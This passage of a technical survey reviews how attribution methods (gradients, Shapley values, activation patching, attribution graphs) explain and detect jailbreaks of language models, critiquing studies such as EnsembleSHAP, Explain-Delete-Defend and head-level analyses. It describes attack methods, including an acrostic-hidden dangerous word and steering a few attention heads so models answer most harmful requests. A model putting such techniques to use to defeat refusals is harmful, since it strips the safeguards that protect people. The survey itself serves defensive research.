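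Chen and colleagues also used gradients to explain why FJD works. They measured how much FJD's added instruction contributed to the first word of the reply, as a share of all tokens' contributions. On Vicuna 7B, the share was higher for harmless prompts than for jailbreak attempts. They take this to mean that jailbreak prompts draw the model's focus away from the instruction. The difference was smaller over the first five or ten words of the reply.

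Prompt length could also explain the lower scores of jailbreak prompts, as it could for attention per word. To correct for length, Chen and colleagues multiply the instruction's share by √(*N*/*m*), where *N* is the total number of tokens and *m* the number in the instruction. This corrects only part of the effect. Suppose every token contributes equally and the instruction has 6 tokens. In an input of 24 tokens, its share is 0.25, which is corrected to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. In an input of 600 tokens, its share is 0.01, which is corrected to only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The AutoDAN prompt printed in the paper is several hundred words long, so jailbreak prompts of that kind would score lower even if every token contributed equally.

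### What an integrated-gradients detector would need

Token Highlighter, GradSafe and the FJD analysis all use ordinary gradients, and Gradient Cuff estimates its gradients by adding noise. Their results therefore don't show how well integrated gradients would identify jailbreak attempts. Integrated gradients produces signed scores and handles saturation, which would fix two weaknesses of Token Highlighter's gradient lengths, but a detector would still have to reduce the token scores to one number.

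Adding up the integrated gradients attribution scores for a prompt wouldn't help. By completeness, the sum equals the prompt's refusal score minus the baseline's. If the baseline's refusal score is the same for every prompt, the sum ranks prompts exactly as the refusal score does, and the refusal score can be computed without gradients. Any extra information must come from how the attribution scores are distributed across the prompt.

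One candidate measure is the share of attribution held by the top 5% of tokens, as in Singh and Chaudhary's study. This share might be unusually high when a refusal score depends almost entirely on a short optimised string, whereas a film-script frame could spread its influence over a hundred ordinary words. Any comparison would have to use prompts of the same length. The top 5% is one token in a 20-token prompt and 30 tokens in a 600-token prompt, so length alone can change the share.

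## Shapley values, and tests of whether an attribution is true to the model

Integrated gradients requires white-box access, but an analyst can estimate Shapley values just by running the model on altered versions of a prompt. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the prompt (words or phrases), and the winnings are a chosen output, such as the refusal score or, if the service returns only text, the share of replies that are refusals. A part's Shapley value is the average change in that output when the part is added, taken over all orders in which the parts could be added. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a family of methods for estimating these values.

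For part *i* of a prompt with *n* parts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where T runs over all sets of the other parts, and v(T) is the output when the prompt contains only the parts in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in T come before *i*.

### A prompt with three parts

Suppose a jailbreak prompt consists of a harmful request H, a role-play frame R and a style instruction S. The refusal score is 0.9 for H alone, 0.3 for H with R, 0.7 for H with S, and 0.1 for all three. Every combination without H scores 0 because there is nothing to refuse. The table shows how much each part changes the score when it is added to the prompt.

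| Order | Change from H | Change from R | Change from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, R, S | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| H, S, R | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| R, H, S | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| S, H, R | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| R, S, H | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| S, R, H | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The values sum to 0.1, which is the full prompt's refusal score minus the empty prompt's. Integrated gradients also have this property, called completeness. The refusal score of 0.1 alone would not distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The Shapley values show that the request raises the score strongly and that the other parts cancel most of this increase. The role-play frame accounts for three-quarters of the reduction.

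A detector could look for large positive values offset by negative ones, but harmless prompts can produce the same pattern. In "How do I kill the lights?", the word "kill" may push towards refusal and "the lights" may cancel that push.

The size of a Shapley value is also easy to misread. R has a value of −0.3, but deleting it from the full prompt raises the refusal score by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7. The value is smaller because it averages R's effect over all orders, and in half of them R comes before H, when there is no refusal to suppress.

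### Sampling words and grouping them

Three words have eight possible combinations, 20 have about a million and 100 have about 10³⁰, so researchers sample random orders of the words instead of testing every combination. For each order, they start with an empty prompt, add the words one at a time and run the model after each addition. One order of 100 words takes 100 runs and gives a single estimate for each word.

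Such estimates are noisy. In the example, R changes the score by −0.6 if H is already present and by 0 otherwise, so no single order gives the correct value of −0.3. The typical error is about 0.06 with 25 sampled orders and 0.03 with 100.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces words in an answer back to a source document without sampling. It replaces the language model with a classifier that compares each word's context with similar contexts in the document. The classifier's exact Shapley values take far less computation, but they describe the language model only to the extent that the classifier behaves like it.

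Grouping words into phrases also reduces the number of runs, but the choice of groups affects what the values can show. If R and S form one group, it gets a value of −0.4 and H keeps its 0.5. If H and R are grouped instead, their group gets 0.2, which hides both the strong push towards refusal and the frame that cancels it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for grouping, proving that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, while scores for groups can.

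Deleting words often creates prompts that no user would write. If an analyst removes "stop others from" from "How do I stop others from pirating my film?", the result is "How do I pirating my film?" The model may react to the broken grammar, or to what now looks like a request for help with piracy. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) therefore offers two alternatives to deletion in its method, ConceptX. One uses GPT-4o mini to write a neutral replacement for each removed word, and the other uses an antonym. Both keep the grammar mostly intact, but the meaning of the new words may affect the reply.

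### Explaining the target model or a separate classifier

Shapley values explain the system whose output is used as v, such as the chat model when v is its refusal score. If v comes from a separate jailbreak classifier, the values explain only why that classifier raised an alarm. For example, SHAP values for the classifier by Nguyen and colleagues could show that a low professionalism score led to the alarm.

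A detector can also use SHAP values as its input. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) did this for adversarial images, which contain small changes that make an image classifier give the wrong label. Saito and Wang computed SHAP values for 10,000 pairs of clean and altered ImageNet pictures and trained simple classifiers on those values. The better classifier identified altered pictures with at least 99.8% accuracy on the held-out fifth of the pairs. They did not compare it with a detector trained directly on the pictures, so the SHAP values may not have been necessary. Huber and colleagues applied the same idea in 2022 to word substitutions that fool text classifiers. Both attacks slightly change an input that the classifier handles correctly. A jailbreak attempt may have no clean original, so these results don't apply directly to jailbreak detection.

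### Deleting the words with the highest scores

Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025), in *Explain-Delete-Defend*, tested both kinds of explanation against GCG jailbreak attempts. They wanted a faster version of Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes many blocks of tokens, runs a safety filter on each shortened prompt and rejects the original if the filter flags any version. Their replacement uses attribution scores to choose which tokens to delete, and deletes only once.

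Method A applies feature attribution to a separate filter, a small text classifier built on DistilBERT. It finds the tokens that contribute most to the filter's "safe" verdict, deletes them and runs the filter again. Djema and colleagues tested it on 520 harmful AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Using SHAP, it detected up to about 75% of attacks, but only after deleting 55% of the prompt. With 25% or less deleted, detection fell below 40% for suffixes of eight tokens or more. Feature ablation, a leave-one-out method, detected only about 30%. A version of Erase-and-Check that reduces computation by trying a random 30% of the deletions still detected more than 90%.

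The test contained no harmless prompts, so the false positive rate is unknown. A filter that flagged every heavily cut text would detect 100% of the attacks. Djema and colleagues also describe Method A as needing two runs of the filter, which leaves out the runs needed to estimate the SHAP values by sampling.

Method B applies SHAP to the target model, Vicuna-7B, and has no filter. It deletes the highest-scoring tokens and has Vicuna answer the rest of the prompt. Deleting the top 5% of tokens reduced harmful replies from 100% to 20%, and deleting the top 20% reduced them to about 5%. The judge model classified nonsensical and generic replies as harmless, so a prompt too damaged to answer counted as a success for the defense. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random deletion, although GCG strings are fragile and might have failed after losing any fifth of the prompt.

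Amara and colleagues did include a random control. Their method, ConceptX, scores only nouns, verbs and other content words. It alters the prompt, compares the model's new reply with a target text, such as the original reply, and estimates how much each word contributes to the similarity. They deleted the highest-scoring word from each of 1,113 short jailbreak prompts from Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model labelled unsafe.

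| Change to the prompt | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Delete a random token | 38.3% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8% |
| Delete the top token from TokenSHAP, an earlier Shapley method | 31.2% |
| Delete the top ConceptX word, scored with neutral replacements | 28.1% |
| Delete the top ConceptX word, scored with deletions | 24.2% |
| Delete the word that GPT-4o mini blames | 23.3% |
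| Add a Self-Reminder | 22.3% |

ConceptX clearly beat random deletion, but the random control could pick any token, including "the". A random content word would have been a fairer control. The best variant scored words by deleting them, so preserving the grammar gave no advantage here. Asking GPT-4o mini for the most harmful word worked slightly better than any Shapley method.

Aiming ConceptX directly at harm didn't help either. A variant that compared replies with the word "harmful" left 31.5% of replies unsafe, about the same as TokenSHAP. For every ConceptX variant, replacing the chosen word with an antonym worked less well than deleting it. When a word had no antonym, as with many harmful nouns, the software inserted a random word.

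These defences can stop an attack without finding the cause of the jailbreak. In the three-part example, H has the largest absolute value, so a defence that deletes the top-ranked part would remove the request and leave the frame. The model would then have nothing harmful to answer, but the deletion wouldn't have restored the refusal. ConceptX probably often does the same, because the words that keep the reply close to the original tend to set its topic. Neither study provides a detector of jailbreak attempts that leaves harmless prompts alone.

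### Finding the request inside a jailbreak prompt

A reviewer may care more about finding the harmful request in a long prompt, or the added string that makes the attack work, than about stopping the attack. Djema and colleagues compared three explainers on 100 AdvBench prompts, each with a 20-token GCG suffix. They report that the top 5% of tokens by SHAP score contained all 20 suffix tokens on average.

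That can't be correct as stated. The top 5% can include 20 tokens only if the prompt has at least 400, and AdvBench requests are about a sentence long. The reported share also falls as the list of top tokens grows, whereas the share of suffix tokens found can't fall. The figure is more likely the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the suffix. In a 40-token prompt where half the tokens are suffix, the top 5% is two tokens. Choosing them at random would give a share of 50% on average. If both are in the suffix, the share is 100%, even though the list misses the other 18 suffix tokens.

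Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, looked instead for the request in prompts made with GCG, AutoDAN and DAN. Their method explains the verdict of RA-LLM, a defence that runs the model on many copies of a prompt, each with some words randomly removed. RA-LLM labels each copy harmful or not by checking the model's reply for keywords. In their tests, Wang and Jia used 500 copies, removed 40% of the words from each, and flagged a prompt if more than 10% of its copies were harmful.

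For a flagged prompt of *d* words, EnsembleSHAP gives word *i* the score

αᵢ = (1/*d*) × P(copy counts as harmful | word *i* is still in it)

Suppose 30% of the copies of a 50-word prompt are judged harmful. Among the copies that keep one word, 45% are judged harmful, so that word scores 0.45/50 = 0.009. Only 25% of the copies that keep another word are judged harmful, so that word scores 0.25/50 = 0.005. The scores of all 50 words sum to 0.30, so they average 0.006. The second word makes a harmful verdict less likely, but its score is still positive, so a reviewer has to compare it with the average.

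The score needs no extra model runs because it reuses the defence's own results. Wang and Jia prove that it ranks words in the same order as exact Shapley values for the share of harmful copies. They tested it on 100 successful jailbreak prompts of each type against Vicuna-7B, counting only those that RA-LLM flagged. The remaining attack success rates suggest that RA-LLM flagged about 99 GCG prompts, 90 AutoDAN prompts and 68 DAN prompts.

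The table gives the share of each method's top 10 words that belonged to the harmful request. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered prompts. The in-context method prompts a language model to infer important words from a list of examples. The first row is an estimate based on the one prompt of each type printed in the paper.

| Method | GCG | AutoDAN | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
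| Random choice (estimate) | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| In-context method | 0.544 | 0.252 | 0.078 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.651 | 0.306 | 0.137 |
| LIME | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| EnsembleSHAP | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.378 |

The GCG scores are high mainly because the request makes up about half of a GCG prompt. EnsembleSHAP helps more on DAN prompts, where the request is a short sentence at the end of a long template, but most of its top 10 words there still come from outside the request. Its top 20 words contained 88% of the request's words in GCG prompts, 53% in AutoDAN prompts and 52% in DAN prompts. LIME's figure for DAN prompts was nearly as high, at 49%.

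The sampled Shapley values did no better than random choice on DAN prompts, probably because they had too few samples. Wang and Jia allowed each method 500 runs, which covers only about five orderings of the words in a 100-word prompt. They also ran the rival methods on Vicuna alone, because explaining the full defence, RA-LLM, would have multiplied the number of runs. RA-LLM had flagged all of these prompts, but Vicuna had answered them, so the rival methods were explaining a different decision.

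For two attacks aimed at GPT-3.5 Turbo, Wang and Jia scored segments of 10 words instead of single words. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of segments changed RA-LLM's verdict for 88% of the prompts from one attack and 94% from the other. Prompts from the second attack averaged 372 words, so this removed about 75 words on average. Without a comparison with deleting random segments, it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the scores.

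EnsembleSHAP finds what made the defence raise an alarm, which is mostly the request. To find what made Vicuna comply, an analyst would have to look at the rest of the prompt.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of an attribution, whether from gradients or Shapley values, by changing the parts of the prompt it marks as important and running the model again. A comprehensiveness test deletes the top parts, which should change the output a lot if the attribution is faithful. A sufficiency test keeps only the top parts, which should change the output little. An insertion test starts from an empty or masked prompt and adds the parts back in order of importance.

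These tests can disagree even when the Shapley values are correct. In the three-part example, H has the largest Shapley value, but deleting it changes the refusal score only from 0.1 to 0, while deleting R changes it from 0.1 to 0.7. The correct Shapley values would therefore fail a deletion test based on their size. They would do better on an insertion test, because adding H to an empty prompt changes the score by 0.9. An analyst who wants to know what suppressed the refusal should delete the parts with the most negative values first. Deleting R raises the score to 0.7, and then deleting S raises it to 0.9.

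Researchers often test an attribution by deleting parts of the input step by step and measuring the area under the resulting curve. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this for answers from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. A smaller area means that the original answer becomes unlikely sooner. Its method, which also traces influence through the model's intermediate text, beat the simpler attributions in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, but the tests used two question-answering datasets rather than jailbreak prompts.

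Comparisons of this kind can be misleading if one method removes more text than another, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares methods at the same expected amount of remaining text. The jailbreak studies need the same control. Deleting any 20% of a prompt damages it, so a study that deletes 20% should compare the result with that of deleting a different 20%.

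A further problem with generated text is that a model may not need the deleted words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deleting the most important sentences had a limited effect, since models could produce plausible text from memory. In a jailbreak prompt, the model may similarly infer a missing noun from the rest of the request, so the attribution to that noun could look unfaithful even though the model used the noun when it was present.

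*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that faithful scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and that the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on. Perturbation methods usually fail the second condition because their blanked-out inputs are unlike the training data. Gradient methods fail the first because they measure the effect of tiny changes rather than of deleting whole words. Training a model on masked text would help with the second condition, but an analyst studying an existing chat model can't do that without changing the model.

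Faithfulness also depends on which system is being explained. Wang and Jia deleted the 10% of words that each method ranked highest in film reviews and counted how often their ensemble of classifiers then gave a different prediction. The prediction changed for 60% of the reviews with EnsembleSHAP, 30% with Shapley values and 6% with LIME. But Shapley values and LIME had been used to explain the single classifier inside the ensemble, so the test doesn't show that they were unfaithful to that classifier.

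### Randomised-weight checks

An attribution could look convincing and still depend only on the input. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a trained model's weights with random ones and recompute the attribution. If the attribution barely changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. They randomise all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer while the others keep their trained weights.

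For the function f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples of image methods whose explanations failed to change in this way. Both methods alter the gradients on their way back through the network. A second check is to train a model on data with shuffled labels, which should also change the attribution.

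Integrated gradients did better. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomized only the last layer's weights in an image model, the rank correlation between the method's original and new attributions fell to nearly zero. Image attributions from DeepLift SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a gradient-like rule, also changed.

Passing this check is a weak result, since an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong about them. Failing it may also be less informative than it seems, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. In its tests, the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed.

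An analyst could test an attribution of the refusal score by computing it for both a safety-trained model and the version from before safety training. If it highlights the film-script frame equally in both, the highlight probably reflects how language models process scripts in general. None of the three Shapley studies of jailbreaks includes this check.

### The impossibility theorem

Deletion and randomisation tests assess attributions case by case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines what users can infer from attribution scores in general. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the features don't interact, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

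The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough. *Sum-of-Parts* describes such a class as complex functions made up of many linear pieces, which seems to fit large neural networks.

Under these assumptions, a user who relies on the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at two common tasks. The first is finding a change to the input that would change the model's decision, such as which words to remove from a jailbreak so that the model refuses. The second is finding out whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, such as whether a jailbreak detector reacts to film scripts instead of harm. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that these methods can give wrong answers with significant probability for very simple models, which don't meet the richness assumption.

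The table shows why complete scores can leave such questions unanswered. It compares the earlier three-part example with a second model that has different refusal scores. Both models score 0 without H.

| Parts in the prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| H and R | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| H and S | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| H, R and S | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values of H, R, S | 0.5, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.1 |
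| Effect of deleting R from the full prompt | +0.6 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, but deleting the frame (R) restores most of the refusal in the first model and none of it in the second, where S alone is enough to suppress the refusal. More sampling would not reveal this difference, because the averages are already exact. To find it, the analyst has to delete R and run the model.

The theorem doesn't affect that kind of direct test, which measures the answer instead of inferring it from the scores. An attribution may still be correct, but an analyst needs further knowledge of the model, or a further experiment, before trusting it. Attribution can still suggest which parts to delete. This helps most with combinations of phrases, since deleting each of 100 words separately takes only 100 runs, the same as one sampled order.

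A detector trained on attribution scores can still work when the scores don't faithfully explain the model. The theorem doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as Token Highlighter's gradient lengths, but that doesn't make them more reliable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry much the same information and equally good models use them differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two phrases appear together in most role-play jailbreaks. One trained classifier may rely on the first phrase and another on the second, so retraining an outside detector could reverse the explanation without changing the detector's accuracy. Averaging over many models gives both phrases similar credit, but the explanation then no longer ranks one above the other.

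### Agreement between methods

Even if SHAP and integrated gradients highlight the same words, that may not confirm that either is true to the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this inside a language model. Instead of words in a prompt, it scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more readable parts. It compared the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and the weights of a probe with the effects of switching features off or strengthening them.

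The methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. Most links between scores and effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Methods that use similar information can make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

A second experiment used pairs of texts that differed by a known sentiment signal. The methods located an inserted signal with an AUROC of 0.792, but a deleted one with only 0.520, barely better than guessing. This result may not carry over from sentiment to refusal. If it does, attribution will work least well on jailbreaks that weaken a refusal signal, because the analyst has to find something missing from the model's activations.

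## Attribution to attention heads and features inside the model

A score for each word shows which words influence the reply, but not how the model processes them. Suppose framing a request as a film script lowers the refusal score by 0.6. The framing may have weakened the model's internal signal that the request is harmful, or that signal may have stayed strong without leading to a refusal. A detector that reads the harm signal would miss the attack in the first case and catch it in the second, even though the word scores could be identical.

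*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input attribution from component attribution, which traces a response to parts of the model. A component can be an attention head, an MLP or a feature, here meaning a direction in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as text about illegal acts. Comparing a layer's activations for two prompts isn't enough to identify the responsible component, because the difference may come from any part of any earlier layer.

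### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero, and reruns the model. Activation patching replaces the component's output with the output it had for another prompt. Suppose a plain harmful request has a refusal score of 4, and the same request in a jailbreak framing has a score of −2. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises the score to 1, the patch has restored half of the lost refusal score, since (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 1/2.

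Patching can also change a single feature and leave the rest of the activation alone:

*h*′ = *h* − *vv*ᵀ*h* + *vv*ᵀ*h*ᵣ

Here *h* is the activation for the jailbreak prompt, *h*ᵣ is the activation for the plain request, and *v* is a unit vector in the feature's direction. If *v* = (1, 0), *h* = (2, 5) and *h*ᵣ = (6, 1), the patched activation is (6, 5).

Patching and ablation test causal claims directly because they change a component and measure the effect. But if patching a head restores the refusal, the attack may still have worked through a different mechanism. If ablating a head changes nothing, another head may do the same job. Setting a component's output to zero can also create activations that never occur in normal use.

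### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that matter to a model's safety. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined what happens to such heads when a jailbreak succeeds. They studied Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, using jailbreak methods including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only those that succeeded where the plain request had failed, which left 176 for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

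One method of scoring attention heads starts by computing a refusal direction, the difference between a middle layer's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. It traces this direction backwards through the heads' value and output matrices. Each head's score is the dot product of its output at the end of the instruction with its own traced-back direction, so a high score means the head pushes towards refusal.

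They sorted the heads by comparing the distributions of these scores for different kinds of prompt. Overlap ranges from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. A head counts as responsive to harm if its scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.5. Among those heads, an overlap below 0.5 between the scores for plain harmful requests and for jailbreaks means that the attack changes the head's behaviour.

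| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Responsive to harm, largely unaffected by attacks | 80 | 43 |
| Responsive to harm, suppressed by attacks | 21 | 20 |
| Responsive to harm, strengthened by attacks | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in the middle layers (5 to 12). The counts depend heavily on the cut-off, which was set at 0.5. Llama 3 has 7 suppressed heads at a cut-off of 0.4 and 45 at 0.6. The analysis also stopped at the layer of the refusal direction, so it couldn't detect important heads in later layers. He et al. studied seven jailbreak methods on five models and located the critical components in deeper layers.

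To test the suppressed heads, Yin and colleagues took plain harmful requests that the models refused and pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal. Changing eight heads made Llama 3 answer 95.0% of the requests and Llama 2 answer 81.6%. Changing all the suppressed heads raised this to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for the same number of random heads. Changing a few heads is therefore enough to stop these models from refusing most of these requests. Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only in this way. Restoring the heads' normal outputs during a jailbreak would test that more directly. The 80 heads that respond to harm but not to attacks would also be a stricter control than random heads, most of which may have nothing to do with harm.

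The strengthened heads explain less of this signal. Suppressing them during attacks reduced the average size of the activations in the middle layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so most of the remaining signal came from elsewhere. Jailbreaks had already weakened the signal by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3 compared with plain harmful requests, though some of it survives successful attacks.

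Yin and colleagues then traced the heads' scores back to the prompt. They multiplied each token's attention weight by how far its value vector points in the refusal direction. This fixes the main defect of norm weighting, which measures a vector's size but ignores its direction. The words of the harmful request affected suppressed and strengthened heads similarly, with median contributions within 0.15 of zero. The words of the jailbreak template contributed about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless prompts. Some gap between the two groups was inevitable because the study had sorted the heads by how attacks changed them, but this analysis traced the gap to the template's words rather than to a different response to the request.

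### Detection from the remaining signal

The signal that survives could be used to detect jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues select components of the model whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. They standardise these activations, combine the largest ones and flag the prompt if the result passes a threshold. The detector uses a broader set of components than the suppressed and strengthened heads. Yin and colleagues call it training-free, but it needs labelled prompts to choose the components. Kawasaki and Lee raised the same objection to Attention Tracker.

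The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless inputs. WildJailbreak and SALAD-Bench test adversarial prompts, while the ten datasets together also include many plain harmful requests. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are models trained for filtering.

| Detector | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, its own refusals | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.797 |
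| Llama 3 8B, internal signal | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.888 |
| Llama 2 7B, its own refusals | 0.581 | 0.885 | 0.664 |
| Llama 2 7B, internal signal | 0.649 | 0.880 | 0.752 |
| Qwen 7B, its own refusals | 0.437 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Qwen 7B, internal signal | 0.985 | 0.907 | 0.860 |
| WildGuard | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.877 |

Qwen 7B gains most from the detector, because the model often answers prompts that its activations mark as harmful. Yin and colleagues studied the heads in two models. In one of them, Llama 2, the internal signal detects WildJailbreak prompts no better than the model's refusals do. The head analysis therefore doesn't predict where the detector will work well.

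Other researchers use head-level findings to strengthen the model itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats the concentration of safety behaviour in a few heads as a weakness and trains models to spread it over more heads, which made them more resistant to several common jailbreaks. *ASGuard* (2025) targets jailbreaks that change a request's grammatical tense. It finds the vulnerable heads by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, learns a scaling factor for each head, fine-tunes the model to refuse while these factors are applied, and then removes them.

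### How an attribution graph works

A head can carry many kinds of information at once, so finding the right head doesn't reveal what passed through it. An attribution graph instead traces how features lead to a reply. The individual numbers inside an MLP rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers train a readable substitute called a transcoder. It receives the same input as the MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

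For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model and record which features are active at each token and layer.
2. Subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's real output. The remainder becomes an error node, which stands for everything the features fail to explain. With the error nodes included, the substitute reproduces the model's output for this prompt.
3. Hold the attention weights fixed and calculate how much each node contributes to later ones. The edge from node *i* to node *j* has the weight *a*ᵢ × ∂*u*ⱼ/∂*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the activation of *i* and *u*ⱼ is the input to *j*. An activation of 2 and a slope of 0.5 give an edge of 1.
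4. Remove weak edges and group similar features, so that a person can read the graph.
5. Strengthen or suppress features in the model to test whether the proposed path affects the reply.

Because step 3 fixes the attention weights, the graph shows what information the heads pass on but not why they attend where they do. If a jailbreak works by redirecting attention, the graph would therefore not explain the most important part of the attack.

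Two scores measure how much of a graph is readable. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. It is usually lower because influence can be lost to error nodes at every step. If 87% of the influence avoided error nodes at each of six steps, only 0.87⁶ ≈ 43% would avoid them along the whole path.

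### A jailbreak traced step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Their substitute had about 30 million features. The jailbreak in their case study hid a dangerous word in the first letters of the words in a meaningless phrase, then told the model to join the letters and explain how to make what they spelled. The model spelled out the word, began to give instructions and then refused to continue.

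In the graph for the first word of the reply, separate features detected the letters, and each promoted part of the answer. The model put the letters together only in the output. Because no feature for the word's meaning was active beforehand, nothing activated the general feature for harmful requests, which combines features for particular kinds of harm.

Once the word was in the reply, the model could process it like any other word and connect it with the request for instructions. Features for harmful requests then became active, but the model didn't refuse until the start of the next sentence. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, features that promote grammatical and consistent text pushed it to finish the current sentence first.

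In this case, the model decoded the disguised request while writing its reply, which is an exception to the idea that a model must decode such a request before answering it. A detector that checked only the prompt would have found no sign of the dangerous word's meaning, but one that also monitored the reply could have stopped it after the first word. The case also gives one reason why a model might partly answer a request and then refuse, a pattern that a score based on the first word would misjudge.

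This analysis covers one prompt on one model, chosen because the graph was informative. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) added an analysis of an unsuccessful jailbreak, but presented it as preliminary work.

### Attribution graphs on open models

*Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, from the security company Zenity, applies the method to small open models. In its first example, a document given to Qwen3-4B contained an injected instruction to answer a politically sensitive question, and the model replied evasively. The graph contained features related to regret and to illegal or unethical acts, as well as features for agreement. Tripling the activations of the regret features made the model refuse outright, while doubling those of five features linked to agreement made it answer fully. The graph's replacement score was 0.45, so more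 than half of the influence passed through at least one error node.

When a jailbreak got Gemma 2 2B to write a phishing email, the graph still included features for cybersecurity and illegal activity. Zenity Labs suggests monitoring for such features but has not measured how often these features appear in harmless conversations. A security trainer's questions about phishing would probably activate many of them too.

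Zenity Labs' *Appendix* reports more detailed tests. Qwen3-1.7B refused a request for a phishing email but complied when a few words about the answer's format followed it. Reversing the sign of a "regret" feature made the model comply with the refused version, while doing the same to a "say sorry" feature changed nothing. Two other features had an effect only when both were reversed, so testing features one at a time would have missed them.

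But the graphs did not show why the extra words changed the reply. The extra words activated features for lists, and suppressing these features did not restore the refusal. In another, partly successful jailbreak, the path from prompt to reply ran through a feature that the analyst couldn't interpret. Doubling this feature produced a strong refusal, but much of its input came from error nodes. Zenity Labs concedes that the feature may only be correlated with the real path.

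In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) paired 30 jailbreak attempts on Llama 2 7B with harmless prompts and measured four differences between the attribution graphs in each pair. One of these, path rerouting, is the average relative change in the strength of the 20 strongest paths. A path whose strength grows from 0.2 to 0.5 has a relative change of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

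Path rerouting correlated with jailbreak success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), while the p-values for the other three measures were all above 0.26. This evidence is weak because only 4 of the 30 attempts succeeded, and some of those are doubtful. For example, one reply counted as a success opens by describing the model as responsible and ethical. The two successes that the paper describes in detail both move from a harmless topic to a harmful one, so rerouting may reflect the change of topic more than the failure to refuse. Comparing each jailbreak with a plain version of the same request would reduce this problem.

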